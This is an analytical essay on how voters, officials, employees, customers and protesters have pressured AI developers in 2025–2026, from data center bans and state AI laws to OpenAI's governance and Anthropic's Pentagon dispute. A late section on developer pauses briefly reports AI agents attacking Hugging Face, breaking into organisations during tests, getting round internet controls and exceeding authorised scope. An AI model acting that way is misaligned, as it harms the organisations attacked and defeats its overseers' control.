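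WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio has more than 200 data centers planned or being built, and that those already permitted or under construction will largely go ahead despite the bans. Conserve Ohio, the coalition that helped write many of the measures, is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban large data centers statewide, which developers would find harder to avoid than the 18 local bans.

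### Whether AI decided the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. Three of the new governors, Hinojosa in Texas, Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Amy Acton in Ohio, had promised to pause construction of large data centers, according to The National. The Associated Press describes narrower promises from Hinojosa and Acton, which could still allow them to approve many data centers. Hinojosa said she would block a permit if the project was a bad deal for Texans or residents had had no say, and Acton said she would block projects that did not meet certain standards.

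The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claimed that the members of Congress most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. The magazine had scored every member from sceptic to booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. It gave the share of boosters among losing senators as "two of the five", or 60%, but two out of five is 40%. The 60% seems to include a third senator, Darlene Graham of South Carolina, who had received $4.5 million from AI donors.

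Even with the arithmetic corrected, the claim does not follow, because Newsweek counted the boosters among the Republicans who lost but not among those who kept their seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 Republicans held seats Democrats could plausibly win and that 26 of them were boosters. If half of the 30 lost for reasons unrelated to AI, we would expect 13 of the 15 losers to be boosters, which is what Newsweek found. Republicans in Congress leaned towards supporting data centers on Newsweek's own scale, so almost any Democratic victory would have produced a list of defeated boosters.

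HeadTopics' *How Democrats used anger over data centers to flip red states*, a copy of a CNN article, describes the Texas Senate race. A group supporting the Democrat, James Talarico, sent mail and online ads to people living within five miles of a proposed or approved data center in 55 counties. The mailers addressed voters by name and blamed Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, for the project. Talarico won Kaufman County, a Republican stronghold with two very large projects, by one percentage point.

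But he also won the whole state by 12 points, and his party had last won statewide in 1994, so many Republican strongholds must have shifted a long way. The result from a single county can't separate the effect of data centers from the national swing. Researchers could test whether the mailers worked by comparing voters just inside the five-mile line with voters just outside it, who would be similar in most other ways.

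Voters' answers also suggest that AI didn't decide most races. About a quarter told the AP Voter Poll that AI data centers were crucial to their vote for Congress, well below the shares who said government corruption or the cost of living was highly important. Concern about data centers overlapped with concern about the cost of living, since many people blamed data centers for their electricity bills, and a quarter of voters is more than enough to affect a close race. But voters who call an issue crucial may still vote for their usual party.

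What candidates did before the election is the better evidence that opposition mattered. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, had opposed a moratorium on data centers. His Republican opponent took a harder line against them, so Crowley came out for a moratorium and for ending a sales tax exemption, and he won. The national swing to Democrats doesn't explain his change of position. According to the monitoring group Data Center Watch, 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor in the races then decided supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. When both parties compete to restrict data centers, opponents of data centers can gain something whichever candidate wins.

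Industry money did little to prevent this. Leading the Future, a political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had raised $140 million by June, according to techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026). Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards, had $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Campaigns spent far more, over $380 million, on television ads mentioning data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on those ads by more than three to one.

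Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had worked on AI safety and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and supported a moratorium on data centers. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying that Bores was polling in single digits until the fund attacked him. Calvin sides with Bores, but the fund did spend heavily against him, and the nomination still went to another supporter of regulation. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that such groups struggled to turn spending into victories that November. Those that backed Republicans would probably have struggled in a Democratic year whatever the issue.

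### What officials have done since the election

Apart from the local bans and Piqua's recall, which were decisions, most of what opponents won on election day was promises. Few officials had been able to carry out those promises by early December because the new governors and legislatures would not take office until January.

In Illinois, a bill to regulate data centers ran into difficulty even though the subject is popular. In the weeks after the election, supporters hoped the existing legislature would pass the POWER Act, a 638-page bill on data centers' use of water and energy and their duties to host communities. Negotiations between environmental groups, labour unions and the industry broke down. When reporters asked the sponsor, Robyn Gabel, what was still unsettled, she answered "everything", according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*. Another of the bill's sponsors had filed a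 48-page alternative that left out most of the disputed rules on water and energy and instead asked state agencies to study them.

In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson offered campaigners part of what they wanted. He promised the most comprehensive regulations in the country and an end to the remaining tax breaks, a change his office says would bring in more than $25 million a year. He did not back a pause, and a coalition of more than 100 organisations that had demanded one said his plan "falls far short", as KNKX's *More regulation, end tax breaks* (2026) reports.

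New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large data centers on her first day. When four legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December it had the support of Nathan Small, a powerful committee chairman who had earlier backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will supply computing power to Oracle and OpenAI. Small says his constituents' worries about electricity prices and water changed his mind. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four legislators, suspects Project Jupiter's supporters are "co-opting those efforts to dilute them" (KRWG, *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026). She has some reason to worry, because a pause on new projects would probably not affect Project Jupiter and would let its supporters help write the rules that follow.

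Colorado's next governor, Phil Weiser, wants a data center law to be among the first he signs, though he is open to tax incentives in towns that are losing coal plants. At least 18 Colorado cities and towns already have data center moratoriums, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026).

Nashville's six-month moratorium on data centers is an early example of a temporary halt leaving new rules in place. Before the moratorium was due to expire in December, the city restricted the size of data centers and how close they could be to schools and parks. Local groups wanted the pause extended because they doubted that the city would enforce these rules. A developer planning a data center beside the zoo was already arguing that they didn't apply to its project, NewsChannel 5's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation*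 reports.

The new Democratic majorities in Congress can investigate the industry, but President Trump, a strong supporter of data centers, can veto their bills. George W. Bush similarly vetoed a timetable for leaving Iraq after his party lost the 2006 midterms. Mark McCarthy of Georgetown University expects Congress to do more to shield households from data centers' power costs than to limit construction. Developers could accept such protections fairly easily, and some may welcome them, because lower household power bills would remove one of their opponents' best arguments.

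### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Governments have conceded much less when campaigners asked for limits on the models themselves. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

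Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. Like SB 1047, it protected whistleblowers and required developers to publish safety plans, but it dropped most of the provisions that could have stopped a developer.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
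| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

The maximum fine for a first violation of SB 1047 would have been at least $10 million, even for the cheapest model it covered. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

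SB 53 is a weak limit that adds an outside check on developers. A developer that publishes a safety plan must now follow it or risk a fine, but the law doesn't prevent any company from training or releasing a model. Surveys, some commissioned by supporters, suggested that most Californians favoured SB 1047. Newsom had little reason to fear voters, though, because he couldn't run for governor again and the outcome wouldn't affect any town's electricity bills.

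New York repeated the pattern. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Seven months later, she again replaced the legislature's demands with a weaker version, this time on data centers, but she kept the pause.

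### The fight over state laws

Congress considered blocking the enforcement of even these modest state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate Republican leaders then tied the ban to federal broadband funding. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, had negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians and children. She then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban altogether. Once the ban was certain to fail, Cruz and nearly everyone else voted with her. The most effective pressure came from people in office. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors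 had objected to losing their powers, and a Republican senator is more likely to listen to them than to protesters.

The administration kept pursuing preemption. Republicans tried to put it into the annual defence bill and failed again, and Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law, so preemption, which the Senate had refused, still depended on the courts or Congress. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

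The executive order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules on AI, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety and, apart from general permitting reforms, on data center infrastructure. Many voters and many Republicans supported the states on these subjects. Opponents of data centers therefore kept their leverage under the administration's plan, while campaigners for limits on models stood to lose theirs.

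### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

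For now the accord is closer to a symbolic change than to a limit. An external auditor could make it more than symbolic if companies gave the auditor full access and published its findings. The accord does show that Trump thought he needed to respond to public concern about AI, which he had not seemed to think when he signed the order against state laws. It is hard to say how much of that shift came from voters, because the attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer had also alarmed officials and companies, and some of the companies were asking for rules themselves. Trump gave up nothing he had wanted, since the accord contained no pause and left the order in place.

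### Whether limits on buildings restrain frontier AI

Many people who vote against a data center mainly want to keep it out of their own town, but others hope to slow AI down. Whether local limits can slow AI depends on how much computing capacity they stop from being built and how much they just move elsewhere.

By the summer of 2026, voters and local opposition had not stopped the overall boom in data center construction. Capacity under construction in the United States rose by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported by The National, even as towns and counties passed moratoriums. It might have risen faster without the opposition. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) says local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, and Data Center Watch put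 the value at $64 billion. Neither estimate separates cancelled projects from those that were delayed or moved to another site.

The midterms could change this, because the five states that replaced Republican governors with Democrats hold 37% of planned American capacity. None of the new governors has promised to stop every planned project, and even if all five did, 63% of planned capacity would remain in other states. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects new state rules to split the country into areas that are open to data centers and areas that are not. If so, developers will keep building in the open states, but they will pay more for land and power there and wait longer for connections.

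Delay still matters to a company racing its competitors. A developer that had planned to train its next model at a Texas site in 2028 can't transfer the land, power contract and half-finished substation to Wyoming. It may lose a year, and its investors may start to doubt the next project. Higher borrowing costs, though, could slow data center construction more than bans in a dozen towns would. On 5 November, amid worries about such a slowdown, the Nasdaq share index, which includes many AI companies, was 11% below its record high.

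A shortage of computing power would not necessarily reduce training. A building permit covers a certain number of megawatts, whatever the chips are used for, and most of the rules that voters approved do not distinguish between training a more powerful model and answering customers' questions. A developer with less capacity than it wanted could raise prices or slow down its chatbot and keep the training run, especially if it feared that a rival would finish first. To restrain frontier development itself, a state would have to set conditions on what the chips do as well as on how much power and water they use. Local officials do not have the inspectors to check this and, in most places, lack the legal authority.

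## What employees, customers and regulators have won from AI developers

Local officials can refuse to approve a data center, but they rarely decide how it is used. Employees, customers, investors and some regulators have more direct leverage over the AI models. Protesters without that leverage may still influence a developer by worrying these groups.

### What a protest does to a share price

Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested in 2007 whether protest worries investors. They collected 342 protests against publicly traded companies, all reported in the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. For each company, they used 239 earlier days of trading to estimate how its share price normally moved with the market. They added up the daily gaps between the actual and expected returns over 26 days, from 20 days before the protest to five days after it. They included the days before the protest because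 investors often hear about it in advance.

On average, shares fell by about 1% relative to what the market's movements would have predicted, or about $10 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. But when King and Soule left out 68 protests that coincided with important company news, such as layoffs or lawsuits, the average fall was only 0.4%. That smaller result is shaky because its test statistic is 1.90, just short of the 1.96 required by the two-sided test they name, although their table marks it as significant. Because the measurement starts early, it could also include a fall caused by the bad news that provoked a protest, before anyone marched.

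Returns were about 4 percentage points lower for protests about labour, and 5.6 points lower for protests about consumer issues, than for otherwise similar protests. Neither a bigger crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a statistically significant difference. Losses were smaller for companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily, perhaps because investors had made up their minds about them.

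Frontier developers get more press coverage than almost any other companies, so investors probably learn little from a march outside a developer's offices. Anthropic had no public share price to fall until it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). King and Soule also didn't examine whether the companies changed their policies afterwards. And some executives can ignore unhappy investors. Google's two founders, for example, control a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

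### Google's staff and two military contracts

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Most Google employees learned of this only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

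On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following March. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google served out the agreed term, so Pi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that employee protests halted its Maven contracts. But the company gave up work it had wanted and could have continued, and the timing leaves little doubt that its staff were the main reason.

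The concession cost Google little revenue, however. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first. Internal emails suggested that it might grow to $250 million a year, but even that was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in 2018. Google also reserved the right to do other military work. Employees had limited what the company did, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir.

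Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the American military too. Some Google employees objected, but not on the scale of the 2018 revolt.

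The campaign against Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, showed that employees had less influence than before. In October 2021, about 90 employees at Google and 300 at Amazon signed an anonymous letter against the contract. On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, and it kept the contract.

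Nimbus was worth far more than Maven was when Google gave Maven up, and far fewer employees publicly opposed Nimbus. Israeli officials also said the contract barred the suppliers from withdrawing because of a boycott, so leaving might have led to a lawsuit. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which made managers less afraid of threats to resign. All these differences favoured the company, so comparing the two cases can't show which difference mattered most.

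Workers have since begun campaigning over job insecurity itself. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for guaranteed severance pay and other protections against layoffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*. The petition drew more signatures than the Maven letter, but from a workforce more than twice as large. Workers asking for severance pay are in a weak position to threaten to leave.

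Microsoft's employees had more success with a narrower complaint. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Workers had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for over a year, and Microsoft had fired some of them. In September the company cut off the services the unit had used for this but kept its other work for the Israeli military. The reports had described a specific violation of Microsoft's terms of service, so the company could act on it without accepting the protesters' other objections.

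### The staff who brought back Sam Altman

The most powerful staff revolt in the industry so far was over the dismissal of a chief executive, not limits on AI. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On paper it was one of the strongest checks on any frontier developer.

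Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had said it would hire them. Altman returned on 22 November. Three of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had by then signed the letter. The board did win an outside investigation, and Altman initially had to stay off the new board. He rejoined it in March 2024 after the investigation concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

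OpenAI's staff had the advantages that the Nimbus protesters lacked. Almost all of them took part, another employer was ready to hire them, and the company would have been nearly worthless without them. They could also promise to end the pressure, since they would go back to work once Altman did. In the terms used for the invented company, *D* was very large and *r* was close to zero.

Many of them also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have wiped out most of that value. Others were loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. Together they used their leverage to defeat the board, whose job was to restrain the company. Employees who own shares may well resist a limit that would make those shares worth less, even if they worry about the technology.

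### Who controls OpenAI

A year later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares but lose control of the business. OpenAI said it needed a conventional structure to raise enough money for frontier development. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, later made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025.

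Opponents of the plan included former OpenAI employees, law professors, Nobel laureates and dozens of California charities. They could not block it themselves, so they wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. These officials supervise charities and could go to court to protect the nonprofit's assets. Elon Musk, a co-founder who by then owned a rival AI company, was also suing to stop the plan.

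On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Negotiations over the details lasted until 28 October.

| | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | What critics wanted | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit gives it up | Nonprofit keeps it | Nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
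| Directors' duty | Balance profit, mission and other interests | Mission comes first | Mission only, on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
| Investors' returns | No cap | Keep the existing cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's share | To be valued by advisers | Full value of what it gave up | About 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion |
| Releasing models | No new check | Independent oversight | A nonprofit committee can halt a release |

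The settlement over OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest that anyone has won from a frontier developer. OpenAI had published its aim beforehand, then gave up part of it and named the officials who had persuaded it. Critics supplied arguments and publicity, but the attorneys general had the leverage because they could have delayed the restructuring in court, and SoftBank's deadline made any delay expensive.

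The concession was easier for OpenAI to accept because it still got most of what its investors needed. They received ordinary shares with no limit on their profits. The nonprofit's control may also be weaker than it looks, because all but one of its directors initially sat on the company's board too. The agreement requires the nonprofit to have at least two directors who aren't on the company's board within a year. To protect the mission, a director who serves on both boards would have to vote at the nonprofit to overrule a decision he or she had just made at the company.

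Campaigners can't easily repeat this success elsewhere. The attorneys general had authority over OpenAI because it began as a charity, and Google, Meta and xAI did not.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Customers can also press a developer to remove limits. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon for its model Claude, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Tom's Hardware reported that in late February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the end of the week to drop the exceptions, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

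On 27 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would let the government keep its products out of military contracts. President Trump ordered the company's products removed from all federal systems the same day, and within hours OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it had refused to allow two uses of its models because it considered current models too unreliable to control weapons by themselves and mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. It added that, as far as it knew, these exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

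Anthropic tried to ease the conflict while keeping the exceptions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during any transition. He also reassured customers that the designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws. It won in California on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Anthropic lost the other case by two votes to one in a federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September.

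The rulings differed partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The Washington majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It accepted evidence of two problems, that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude which it would not answer, and that the company had called a possible operation a breach of its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths.

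The evidence looks thinner in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The two courts also disagreed about motive. The California judge saw the order as punishment for speaking publicly about AI, while the Washington majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted it. Even if the majority was right, the government could have switched to a supplier that accepted its terms by cancelling the contract. The order went further and forbade other contractors to use Anthropic's product in their military work, which made refusing much more expensive for Anthropic than losing $200 million.

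Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. Investors still bought more than $80 billion of its shares when it went public in November, so the dispute had not stopped it from raising money.

Under Luders's model, a company facing losses on this scale should waver unless it thinks it would lose even more by conceding. Conviction is one explanation for Anthropic's refusal, and the exceptions already in its terms before then are evidence of it. Conceding might also have angered its employees, many of whom joined because of its reputation for caution. In either case, the dispute shows that a developer can keep a limit it wants, even under severe pressure.

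It also shows how a government can make such limits riskier to adopt. Unless the ruling is overturned, any contractor that restricts how the Pentagon uses its product has to consider that it could be excluded. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

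### The boycott of ChatGPT

Customers pushed in the opposite direction from the Pentagon. The QuitGPT campaign was already urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a group supporting Trump. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon brought the campaign many more supporters. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

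Organisers claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken part, though they counted some who had only shared messages. Even if all of them had left ChatGPT, they would have been a small share of its hundreds of millions of weekly users. The percentage rise in uninstalls looks large because few people delete the app on an ordinary day.

On 2 March Altman admitted that the agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would add an explicit ban on using its systems intentionally to spy on Americans, but he kept the contract. OpenAI had already said that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, so the new wording mostly tightened an existing promise. OpenAI employees and outside lawyers had also criticised the terms, and the change came too quickly for anyone to separate their influence from that of the customers' boycott.

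The boycott was unusually easy to join because people could install Claude as a substitute in a minute. Switching to Claude also meant that the boycott punished one developer by rewarding another. This could encourage developers to compete over surveillance safeguards, but it could not reduce the training of more powerful models, since Anthropic trains those too.

### Marches on the developers' offices

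The group Stop the AI Race organised the largest San Francisco marches of 2026. Its founder, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. Financial Express (2026) quotes the group's original demand that the head of every major developer promise to pause frontier development if all the others credibly did so. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* explains that people could keep using existing models during such a pause, and researchers would move to safety work and narrower applications.

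By autumn the protesters were asking more of governments. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) describes a September march that ended at City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local state of emergency over AI. A newer organisation, Irreplaceable, called a national walkout in October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. The group's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including the union National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that in November Stop the AI Race asked Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities.

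Reports of turnout often differ. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) gave a much lower figure for the March protest than Trazzi did.

| Date, 2026 | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | About 300 (Transformer) | Slower development, citizens' assemblies |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 (organiser); "dozens" (Campbell) | Conditional pause by developers |
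| 11 July | San Francisco | About 400 (Financial Express); over 200 (Hindustan Times) | Conditional pause by developers |
| 17 September | San Francisco | "Dozens" (Africanews) | Pause until safeguards and international rules exist |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen outside OpenAI (KQED) | Freeze on development, federal rules |
| 14 November | About 20 cities | About 150 in San Francisco; about 100 in Paris (organiser) (La Nación) | US–China treaty against superintelligence |

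The protests spread to more places, but attendance in San Francisco peaked in July. Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the 1982 nuclear freeze march, which was thousands of times larger than any of the San Francisco marches.

None of these protests produced a visible concession from a developer. Financial Express found no direct response to Stop the AI Race's demands. The group's website cites an interview in which Hassabis, asked about a collective pause, said "I think so", but that interview took place in January, before the group's first march. The Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for comment in July and got no reply. Silence isn't among the six institutional responses that Pi and colleagues identified, probably because organisations need those tactics only when they have to answer.

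The silence is more surprising because the original demand seems so easy to meet. An executive who promised to pause if everyone else did would not have to pause until everyone else agreed. But the promise would also give protesters a public standard to hold the company to and invite questions about why it was racing, and a company under little pressure has no reason to accept even those small burdens.

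The marches might still matter if they influence people with more leverage. On 17 September the protesters urged staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and to campaign for international limits. Some employees share their fears. Irreplaceable's website quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who said that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down". But Gao still worked at OpenAI when he wrote that, and one resignation doesn't threaten a company as the 700 signatures at OpenAI did in 2023.

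### Why developers paused in August and September

Soon after the July march, developers began pausing some of their work. Incidents, test results and the risk of legal trouble explain these pauses better than pressure from the march does, although the pauses are the closest thing yet to what the marchers had asked for.

| Announced or reported, 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | What had happened |
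|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got round its internet controls on 20 September |
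| 28 September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported the September pause, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

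Each pause followed a specific failure and mostly covered the activity in which the failure had occurred. Timing alone cannot show whether the attack on Hugging Face or the protesters' march on OpenAI's office prompted the August pause, because the attack began on 11 July, the day of the march. But the pause was much narrower than the marchers' demand. OpenAI restricted certain training while it improved its controls, and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after restarting its largest run.

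A pause to repair a fault may also serve the developer's own aim. Customers don't want an agent that ignores the limits of its task, so OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra even without protests. Such a decision is more like a carmaker's decision to delay a model with faulty brakes than a government's decision to give in to its opponents.

Legal risk is harder to rule out as a motive. Breaking into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits. In late September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, also confirmed an investigation of several developers. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI might have paused partly to show regulators that it could control its models. A Senate investigation opened only in September, so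 it can't explain the August pause, though it could have influenced the later ones.

Public opinion may have mattered indirectly. An incident harms a developer partly because angry voters encourage officials to investigate and customers to leave, so a developer that expects such anger will try harder to prevent another. This is plausible, but the marches were too small to show it, and the companies haven't published the internal discussions that might. In their public explanations, the companies cite only failures that executives would have had reason to fix anyway. Amodei's call in September for developers to slow down together also came after the incidents, and he asked for outside evaluators and coordination between companies before any lasting slowdown.

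Six months before its August pause, Anthropic withdrew a broader promise to pause. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Semafor and Transformer reported that under a new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Three days later, it told the Pentagon that no punishment would change its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

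The two decisions are easier to reconcile if we compare how much each limit would restrict Anthropic. The exceptions in the Pentagon contract excluded two uses of a model that Anthropic could still sell to everyone else. The old pledge could have stopped it from training its next model at all. Nobody outside the company had enough leverage to make it keep the pledge, which it could withdraw by publishing a new document. OpenAI can't change its October 2025 terms as easily, because it agreed to them with two attorneys general who can take it to court.

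## Whether competition with rivals cancels domestic pressure

Anthropic's retreat from its old pledge to pause reflects the most common objection to limits on AI. A company or country that accepts a limit alone loses ground to a rival that doesn't. In Luders's terms, competition raises the concession cost, so voters and employees may press as hard as before and still fail.

How much ground a developer loses to rivals by accepting a limit depends on how long the limit delays it and how large its lead is. A developer nine months ahead can spend two weeks on an outside test and stay ahead, while one that is level with its rivals falls behind with any delay. The leader may not know how far ahead it is, because its rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

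A national law solves part of the problem by holding every American developer to the same limit. None falls behind another, and only foreign rivals gain an advantage. The Nashville stores did something similar when they all desegregated on the same day.

### Two kinds of race

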